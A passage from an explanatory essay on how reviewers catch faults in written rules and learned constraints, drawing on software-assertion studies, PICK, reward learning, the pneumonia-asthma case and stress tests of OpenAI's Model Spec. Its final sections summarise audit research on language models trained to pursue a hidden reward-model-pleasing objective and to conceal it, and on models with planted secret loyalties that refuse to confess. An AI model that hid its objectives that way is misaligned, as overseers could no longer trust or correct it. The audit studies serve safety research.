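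The experiment provides less evidence about omissions. Participants rated how completely each assertion described the function's behaviour, and the researchers compared the ratings with a separate measure of how many bugs the assertion could catch. The rank correlation was 0.18, which Kaufman and colleagues take as a sign that developers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones. They can do this to some extent, but the correlation accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ranks, so one person's rating would be a poor guide to what a rule leaves out. Averaging many reviewers' ratings might work better.

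### Explanations in plain language

Some of the assertions came with a comment in English. The comment could match the assertion exactly, describe a stricter one, describe a looser one, or describe one that was stricter in some ways and looser in others. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but they did not. Even exact comments brought no significant improvement over having no comment, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on the assertions that had them.

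When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, the odds of a right answer were 42% lower than with an exact comment. Accuracy was 54.3% with these incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment, although the researchers don't report that difference as significant. People were more confident with an incomplete comment (4.25 out of 5) than with none (3.99).

An incomplete comment is a low-fidelity verbalization, and it is easy to produce. For example, the English explanation of the motorway clause mentioned only two of its nine conditions. An owner who reads a short, clear but incomplete account of a learned constraint may reach a worse verdict and be more confident in it. The evidence for this is moderate, because the researchers made several comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

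English wording may still help with other tasks. In *The understandability of OWL statements in controlled English* (2013), Tobias Kuhn tested Attempto Controlled English, a restricted form of English in which every sentence has exactly one logical meaning. Participants looked at a diagram of a small invented world and decided whether statements about it were true. They understood the controlled English better than a more formal notation, and needed less time. English wording brought no such gain for the capture-the-flag rules. One likely reason is that Kuhn's participants only had to compare a statement with a diagram, while the capture-the-flag players had to imagine every plan that a rule allowed. Better wording does little to shorten that search.

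### How reviewers reach a verdict

To see how people decide, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud about the five functions in the table above. Each person saw three faulty assertions and two sound ones, all with exact comments. The researchers identified five strategies:

- comparing the parts of the assertion with the parts of the description, one by one
- tracing how data moves through the assertion
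- trying an example that the assertion accepts
- trying an example that the assertion rejects
- relying on intuition

Comparing parts seemed to make the task easiest. One participant noticed at once that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion". Comparison works when a part is missing or extra, but less well when every part is present and the logic fails in an unusual case, such as a list that contains the same number twice.

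People judged an assertion faulty in 29 of the 50 responses, and in 18 of those they worked through a counterexample. But in 14 of the 18, they already suspected a fault and used the counterexample to confirm it. People may therefore never look for a counterexample to a faulty rule that seems plausible. Participants used intuition in 12 responses, which included seven of the 11 wrong answers.

The ten people gave 39 right answers out of 50 (78%), much better than in the main experiment, even though people there had trouble with three of the five functions. Having to explain their reasoning may have made them more careful, but ten people are too few to be sure.

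The best strategy requires a second text to compare with the rule. The programmers had a written description of what the function should do. The owner of a household robot can't easily use the same strategy, because they have only a general idea of what the robot should avoid. This is another reason for the owner to write that idea down before reading the rule.

### Rules inferred from recorded runs

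The household program forbids the rug because no recorded trip crossed it. Daikon, a tool for software engineers, works in a similar way. It records a program's values during several runs and prints statements about those values that were true every time, called invariants. Some of these statements held only because the recorded runs left out cases in which they would be false.

One of Daikon's mistakes involved a stack, a store from which a program takes back the most recently added item first. If the stack is empty, a request for the top item returns "null", a marker for "nothing". Daikon inferred that the request returns null only when the stack is empty. But a program can also put a null on the stack, which none of the recorded runs had done. If the invariant were used as a rule, it would forbid this legitimate case.

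*Understanding User Understanding* (Staats, Hong and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people can identify incorrect invariants inferred by Daikon. Eleven graduate students and 19 undergraduates in South Korea each received a printout of one Java program with 84 to 127 of Daikon's invariants, of which 17% to 35% were incorrect. They first spent 20 to 25 minutes studying the program and writing five invariants of their own. Then they marked each of Daikon's invariants as correct or incorrect, or left it blank.

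| Students | Program | Correct invariants accepted | Incorrect invariants rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | Stack | 90.9% | 55.5% | 1.5 |
| Graduate | Matrix | 75.9% | 73.9% | 1.3 |
| Graduate | Polynomial | 71.4% | 46.1% | 0.5 |
| Undergraduate | Stack | 74.5% | 41.4% | 0.4 |
| Undergraduate | Matrix | 69.0% | 60.1% | 0.8 |
| Undergraduate | Polynomial | 68.3% | 54.7% | 0.6 |

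The last column is again calculated from the averages, and each row covers only three to seven people. On average, students misclassified between 9.1% and 31.7% of the correct invariants and between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect ones. The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the upper figure for correct invariants, but the detailed results support the 31.7% in its abstract.

In both groups, students were significantly better at judging correct invariants than incorrect ones. Four of the six sensitivities fall between 0.4 and 0.8, close to the 0.6 for the Python programmers. This agreement is encouraging because the experiments were 14 years apart and used different languages, tools and kinds of reviewer. In all six rows, the students also leaned towards approval, though the graduates with the matrix program did so only very slightly.

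Staats and colleagues had expected people to miss faults, but not to reject so many sound invariants. The household equivalent would be an owner who deletes the rule about the computer desk because they wrongly imagine a case in which it fails. A reviewer who tests each rule properly can catch this kind of mistake, because the test shows that the supposed counterexample doesn't break the rule.

The researchers also tested whether difficulty in judging an invariant correlated with its length, its operators, the number of variables, or the student's grades, experience and confidence, but no correlation exceeded 0.3. Most invariants were easy for some students and hard for others. Those that over 80% of the students missed tended to involve unexpected behaviour. For instance, a comparison function treated two nulls as unequal, so the seemingly obvious statement that a list equals itself could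 be false, and a reader who assumed the ordinary meaning of "equal" couldn't find the fault by reading more carefully.

In both experiments, people judged whether a text matched a program that they could see and had to treat as correct. An owner has to judge whether a rule matches what the household wants, which is harder to look up but more familiar. The faults in both experiments were also over-restrictions, so neither detection rate measures how often people would notice that an inferred rule fails to cover the vase.

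An earlier study of Daikon, which Staats and colleagues discuss, had more encouraging results. Participants found it fairly easy to remove incorrect invariants, but they had help from a second program that tried to verify the code and reported problems. People may do much better when software finds the difficult cases for them.

### Judging cases instead of rules

PICK, short for Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout, takes over that search. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built it for people who ask a language model to write a formal rule. Instead of reading the rule, the user answers questions about particular cases:

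1. The user describes the rule in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate rules, usually about four.
3. The program computes two cases that some candidates allow and others forbid.
4. The user says whether each case should be allowed, or answers "unsure".
5. Each answer counts for or against every candidate, including those that played no part in choosing the case.
6. The program drops a candidate after two votes against it, and repeats steps 3 to 5 with the rest.

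Suppose the robot's software is choosing between "no cups near the desk", "no liquids near the desk" and "nothing near the desk", the three constraints that fitted the forty trips equally well. The owner might answer four questions about what the robot may carry past the desk:

| Object | Owner's answer | No cups | No liquids | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase of flowers in water | Forbid | Against | – | – |
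| Towel | Allow | For | For | Against |
| Bowl of soup | Forbid | Against | – | – |
| Newspaper | Allow | For | For | Against |

After these answers, "no cups" and "nothing near the desk" each have two votes against them, so only "no liquids" remains. A candidate gets no credit for forbidding something the owner also forbids, because otherwise "nothing near the desk" could win by forbidding everything. The owner didn't have to think of the vase, because the program produced it as a case that one candidate allowed and another forbade.

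Sometimes the user's answers eliminate every candidate, either because none fits or because the answers conflict. Both are good reasons not to install any of them. The user can then rewrite the description, and the program applies the earlier answers to the new candidates. In early trials, a single vote eliminated a candidate, and many people ended up with no candidates left. Requiring two votes made this much less common.

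### What PICK achieved

In the first two studies, 50 people per group worked on each type of rule. All had programming experience and were recruited through an online site. A control group read the candidate rules and chose one, or said that none was right. The other two groups judged cases, one with the candidates on the screen and one without.

The first study used regular expressions, compact patterns that determine which strings of text a program accepts. The second used access-control policies, which determine who may do what with a document or a computer. These are the shares of people who ended with the right answer:

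| Problem | Read the candidates | Judged cases, candidates visible | Judged cases, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Pattern: times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Pattern: dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy: servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

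People who judged cases never did worse than people who read. Both groups that judged cases did significantly better on the a-and-b words, the dates and the accounting policy. Only the group with hidden candidates did significantly better on the times, and only the group with visible candidates did significantly better on the gradebook. Neither group did significantly better on the variable names or the servers.

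One task used words made of a's and b's. The pattern had to accept any word of at least two letters with a b in every even position. Among people who read the candidate patterns, 19 of 50 chose one that accepts only words of even length. That pattern looks right but wrongly rejects "aba". People can judge "aba" in a few seconds when they see it, but they need some luck to think of it themselves.

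The date results call for more caution, because none of the candidates was correct and people scored a point by eliminating all of them. PICK also eliminates every candidate when someone answers inconsistently. In the policy study, where a correct candidate was always present, each group that judged cases was two to four times as likely as the readers to end up with no policy. Some people probably got the dates right only because they answered inconsistently. For a household robot, ending up with no rule would still be safer than choosing a faulty one, because the owner would know that something was wrong. Of the 50 people who only read the date patterns, 32 chose a faulty one.

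Letting people see the candidates while they judged cases made no significant difference. For these problems, the written rule apparently added little once people had good examples to judge.

Prasad and colleagues reused temporal logic problems from two earlier studies in which people trained in the logic had written formulas. They took the candidate formulas from those people's answers, including wrong ones. Fifty people who were not assumed to know the logic then judged sequences of coloured lights. These participants reached the right formula 56.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% and 44.0% for the trained people.

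Most of that advantage came from one problem, in which a red light had to be on exactly once. The groups did not differ significantly on the other two. The tasks also differed, since the trained people had to write a formula while PICK's users only had to recognise suitable sequences. The right formula was always among PICK's candidates. Novices can therefore choose a formula they couldn't read, but 44% of the attempts failed.

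The workload in the temporal-logic study was moderate. People who found the right formula needed a median of 8 judgements to choose among three candidates, 16 to choose among seven and 14 to choose among nine.

None of these studies compared PICK's carefully chosen cases with random ones. The control groups had no cases, so part of the gain could come from thinking about concrete examples of any kind. Random cases would probably do worse when the candidates differ only on rare cases, such as an odd-length word.

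### When cases are hard to judge

Concrete cases are not always easier than general questions. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that gives people multiple-choice questions about a program's general behaviour. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original record? Each answer rules out the candidate programs that behave differently.

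Eighteen computer science students answered such multiple-choice questions and also used existing tools that ask for the correct output on a specific input. They were right on 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.1% of the questions asking for an output, and both kinds took about the same time overall. Accuracy differed most in tasks with photographs, where people had to find every relevant object in a crowded picture and often missed some.

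This is consistent with PICK's results, because its users gave a yes-or-no verdict on a short string or request, while the students had to produce a whole table or label a whole photograph. The difference seems to be how much work the answer takes. "May the robot carry this vase past the desk?" is easy to answer, but someone told to "Mark everything in this photo of the living room that the robot should avoid" is likely to leave out the same things as someone starting from a blank page. A question in Socrates's style could list a cup, a vase and a towel, and ask which the robot may carry past the desk.

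Another weak point of Socrates is that a language model translates its logical questions into English. If the model mistranslates a question, an owner could answer the English version correctly and still eliminate the right rule. Barnaby and colleagues think mistakes are unlikely with their small vocabulary, but they don't formally check the translation.

### What PICK needs from a rule

PICK treats a rule as the set of cases it allows. To compare two rules, it must find a case that only one of them allows, or establish that there is none. The rule language therefore has to let a program negate rules, combine them with "and", and decide whether two rules are equivalent. The program also has to generate examples quickly, and people have to find those examples easy to judge. Prasad and colleagues did not apply PICK to database queries, partly because a person may have to check a query's result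 against large tables.

The household cost function would qualify as a plain table. A program can convert two such tables into lists of permitted and forbidden actions, compare all 250,000 entries and print the differences. If a constraint limits the total cost of a trip, the program has to compare whole trips instead of single actions, which it can still do in a small house.

Prasad and colleagues don't discuss cost functions, but I infer from their requirements that a neural cost function doesn't qualify as it stands. A program can easily check whether a network forbids a given case, but a robot's camera can produce far too many images to try them all. Without a practical way to search them, the program can't guarantee that it will either find a disagreement between two large networks or prove that there is none. A disagreement that it does find may involve an image that no real room could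 produce, or a list of joint angles that means nothing to the owner.

### Could learned cost functions supply the cases?

A partial search could still be useful. An engineer could train several networks on the same forty trips, starting each from different random values, and apply them all to a large collection of realistic trips. If the networks disagree about whether a trip is allowed, the demonstrations probably don't determine the answer, and the owner could decide whether to allow it.

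Researchers already choose questions in this way when they learn reward functions. According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), disagreement within a group of models is the most common measure of uncertainty for this purpose. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, come closest to a version of PICK for neural networks. They keep 16 reward networks and look for pairs of recorded movements that the networks rank differently. If p is the share of networks that prefer the first movement, the disagreement score is

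4p(1 − p)

which is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. The program asks about a pair only if the score exceeds 0.75, so at least five of the 16 networks must take the minority view. The answers then eliminate networks, as votes do in PICK.

The method can also handle wrong answers. If the engineer expects up to 20% of the answers to be wrong, the method keeps any network that matches at least eight answers in a batch of ten. In a simulated walking task with 30% wrong answers, the method scored 417, compared with 277 for an earlier method and 473 for the true reward function.

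But a computer program gave all the answers in these tests, and its errors were random, whereas people's mistakes are often systematic. If owners tend to approve whatever looks normal, they may all make the same mistake about the vase, and a method that tolerates only random errors would not correct it. The tests also measured how well the robot learned, not whether anyone noticed a fault.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes a program that samples several constraints consistent with the demonstrations and finds where the most uncertainty remains. It then chooses a start and a goal for a new demonstration that should pass close to that place. In the household example, it might prompt the owner to steer a cup from the hall to the far side of the study, which would show whether the owner avoids the cello. This could repair an omission even if nobody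 had noticed it.

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets people correct a robot while it moves. Each correction gives only a direction, such as left or right, and rules out some possible constraints. The constraint is a weighted sum of features. If no combination of weights fits the corrections, the program reports that it cannot represent the true constraint, which resembles PICK's result when every candidate drops out. In tests with people, on two simulated games and a real robot arm that poured water, the method needed tens of corrections. But people can correct the robot only if they notice that it is about to make a mistake, and they often miss problems of this kind.

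There is also evidence that disagreement between models points to faults in written rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios in which a language model must favour one value over another, and compares the responses of twelve leading models. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the developers' written specifications were 5 to 13 times as common. The researchers traced the problems to contradictions between principles, ambiguous wording and a lack of detail. A reviewer with time to check only a few hundred scenarios would do well to start with the ones that produce strong disagreement.

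No published experiment appears to have tested whether showing people the cases on which networks disagree helps them find errors in a learned constraint. PICK's results make it plausible, since the owner's part of the task would be almost the same. The main risk is that all the networks make the same mistake. If all 16 learned from trips with cups and all of them allow the vase, the program will never show the owner a case with the vase. PICK can fail in the same way if every candidate rule has the same omission, so the owner would still need some cases that did not come from the machine.

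## Errors found and missed in systems built for use

Researchers who plant a fault in an experiment know where it is, but in a system built for real use, someone first has to suspect that something is wrong. How they came to suspect it is often the best evidence of what made the fault visible.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random patient who survived,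 so guessing would score 0.5.

Another method produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team found this rule and asked the project's doctors about it at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

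Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care (both numbers are invented). If the hospital gives them intensive care, a model trained on its records learns a 5% risk, well below the 11% death rate among all patients in one of the project's datasets. A hospital that relied on the model would send these patients home, where their risk would be at least 20%.

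Testing the model on more patients from the same records wouldn't have revealed this error, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care. A model that correctly treated asthma as dangerous would have scored worse on the test.

The project team inferred that the neural network must have learned the asthma pattern because a simpler method had found it in the same data, though nobody had observed it in the network itself. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but in a single weight that someone could set to zero or make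 positive.

Giving the network two patients who differed only in whether they had asthma would have been a quick test. But only someone who already suspected a problem with asthma would have thought to try it, just as the robot's owner has to think of the vase before looking up its cost.

The case became a standard argument for readable models because the error was dangerous, easy to explain and invisible in the accuracy score. The usual objection to readable models, that they predict less well, did not hold in at least one dataset. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a coloured map for each of a few pairs of features. On 14,199 pneumonia patients it scored 0.858, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to read.

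The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its curves showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but left the question for further investigation. Another curve showed roughly constant risk for heart rates between 40 and 120. The records contained no heart rates in that range, apparently because the hospitals entered normal ones as zero. A doctor looking only at the curve could easily have mistaken the lack of data for evidence that all these heart rates are equally safe.

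Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the original model good for health insurers, who need to predict outcomes under the care that patients normally get. It needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. A reviewer could read every curve correctly and still approve the model for a use it doesn't suit.

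### Stress-testing published rules

Written rules for language models have a different weakness, which is that two reasonable rules can conflict when they apply to the same request. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that sets out how its models should behave. A careful reader can see some of its problems. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that rules with the same level of authority could conflict. But to check the rules against each other, a reader would have to imagine the requests that bring them into conflict.

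*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* describes a method for producing such requests automatically. Researchers at Anthropic and other organisations outside OpenAI drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which an answer could not fully satisfy both values. In one request, a user wants to tell the company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs.

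Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure. If five answers score 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, the disagreement is about 2. If they score 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, it is about 0.5. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high.

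Three language models then judged whether the answers from five OpenAI models complied with the April 2025 version of the Spec. An answer passed if most of the judges found it compliant.

| Requests (1,000 of each kind) | All five answers passed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

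The last column is the most useful for finding faults in the rules. A reviewer who read 1,000 high-disagreement requests would find 51 where every answer failed, compared with 11 in 1,000 random requests. If the rules were clear and consistent, the wider variety of answers to high-disagreement requests should make it more likely that at least one was acceptable.

Some of the 51 requests may have been hard ones that all five models handled badly, even if the Spec was not at fault. The researchers examined examples and found real problems, but they don't report what share of the flagged requests came from faulty rules.

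Two instructions in OpenAI's Spec conflicted for some research questions. Models were told to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid providing dangerous information, so both answering and refusing broke a rule. The Spec also gave judges no basis for preferring refusals that offered other help. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm, and only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, but the judges passed all of these answers.

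This method misses faults that all the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers considered this a violation because the Spec called for presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion and included an example in which the model helps to plan a tobacco company without moralising. OpenAI could reply that its rules also require factual accuracy. Either way, a reviewer who examined only high-disagreement requests would have missed this case.

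The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers and o3 flagged 35.5%. They agreed on 67.5% of the answers, compared with about 51% expected by chance at those rates. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it for leaving out established science. The researchers interpret such disagreements as signs of ambiguous wording, which seems right in this case, since people could easily disagree about whether an omission is a factual error.

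The results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. All five answers failed for 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement when judged by majority vote, and for 49.4% when any one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer.

If OpenAI had trained its models on a learned reward function and published no rules, outsiders could still have seen the models give conflicting answers, but not traced the conflict to two particular sentences or known which answers OpenAI had intended.

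### Public review of OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare their views with the company's Model Spec, but they didn't review the Spec itself. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time, and disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

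Participants could therefore expose a problem in a rule they had never read, much as PICK's users could choose among formulas by judging cases. But the 80% doesn't show that the text is 80% right. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have filled gaps in the Spec, and those omissions would then have counted as agreement.

OpenAI separated proposals to change a principle from proposals to clarify one that already matched what people wanted but was unclearly worded. One adopted clarification concerned political content, according to LLMBase's summary of the announcement, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI's October 27, 2025 version of the Spec allows political content written for a broad audience, "regardless of the political topic", as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular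 person or group. It also includes an example in which the model criticises conversion therapy as harmful. This fits the survey's finding about pseudoscience, though OpenAI doesn't credit the survey there.

OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that were popular with participants. It declined to allow more political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and it deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults, pending more research and product work. The first decision shows a limit of reviewing one case at a time. A single tailored message may look harmless, and someone who judges only that message has no reason to consider what happens when a million people receive one.

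OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed rules: an automated method and a researcher who read the responses. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this preference. OpenAI didn't ask the participants to review the final proposals, so nobody checked whether the new wording matched what they had meant.

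A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), made the public's reasons easier to inspect by publishing about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 prompts, many of them written by the participants. Conflicts are easy to find in the full list. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version, which keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, is much easier to read but doesn't show that people disagreed. Both versions were right a little over 60% of the time when predicting which of two new answers a person would prefer, so this test doesn't reveal what the shorter version leaves out.

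OpenAI reports in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that many changes since the first version came from public feedback, including feedback forms and published critiques. It argues that written rules help people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a bug or intended. This is an advantage over a learned function, where a surprising value could be either.

With a published text, OpenAI can also test whether its models' behaviour matches the rules. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used language models to help write 596 prompts for 225 clauses and points of the Spec. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The test could miss many mismatches because it has fewer than three prompts per clause, mostly from simple everyday situations. It also measures only compliance, so it can't detect a bad rule.

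Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records another revision on October 29, 2026, which reorganised the Spec around five values and dropped most of its detailed style guidance. Some of the faults reviewers found in 2025 may therefore no longer exist.

### A planted objective

Reviewers of a learned objective may have no text to read. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) tests whether they can still find a fault in it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model at Anthropic to pursue an objective nobody would want, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective.

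The model's objective was to do whatever it had learned reward models prefer, whether or not that helped the user. The researchers first trained it on made-up documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others it had not been trained to exploit. They also trained it not to reveal its objective when asked.

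Three teams had access to the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often name.

Access probably made the difference, but four teams are too few to be sure. If access had no effect and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance of it being the team without access. That team lacked both the parameters and the data, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more.

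This audit was easier than inspecting most learned constraints would be, because the training data included documents that described the reward models' supposed flaws in plain English. A team that found those documents could read much of the answer. The forty recordings of the household robot, by contrast, contain no sentence about the rug. If the objective had been a written instruction to please reward models at the user's expense, anyone who read it would have objected. But reading the developer's published rules for good behaviour would not have revealed the objective, because the fault was in what the model had learned.

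A follow-up, *AuditBench* (2026), used an AI agent instead of human teams and tested 56 models instead of one. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or secret loyalty to a country, and would not confess to it when asked. The agent did best with tools that had other language models write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent reach the right conclusion. Similarly, people who overlooked the bug in the strategy game's bars had the evidence but did not notice what it meant. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a success rate from one set of planted faults may not apply to another.

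### Errors that nobody recorded

Faults enter the record only after somebody finds them. Suppose that a company reviews its written rules and its learned cost functions, with these invented results:

| | Written rules | Cost functions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual faults | 20 | 100 |
| Share that reviewers find | 50% | 10% |
| Faults on record | 10 | 10 |

The written rules still contain 10 faults and the cost functions 90. Someone who counted only the recorded cases would think the two forms were equally safe and equally easy to check.

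The recorded faults are also likely to be the more noticeable ones. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what almost everyone believes. If the same method had learned a rule that exaggerated the danger of old age, the team might not have questioned it. Omissions are probably underrepresented too, because they are harder to notice. Researchers also have more reason to publish when a method finds faults. In all of these cases, the published account comes from people who developed or ran the method.

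The reviewers also had very different resources. The pneumonia team could question doctors in person. The stress test used language models to judge thousands of answers, OpenAI's participants saw at most 20 prompts each, and the audit teams had several days and specialised software. If one group found more errors than another, the reason could be its time or tools rather than the form of the rule.

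Companies could estimate how many faults reviewers have missed by having two people review the same rules separately. Suppose one finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the faults that the first found, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of the total, which would be 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both tend to overlook the same faults, the true number will be higher.
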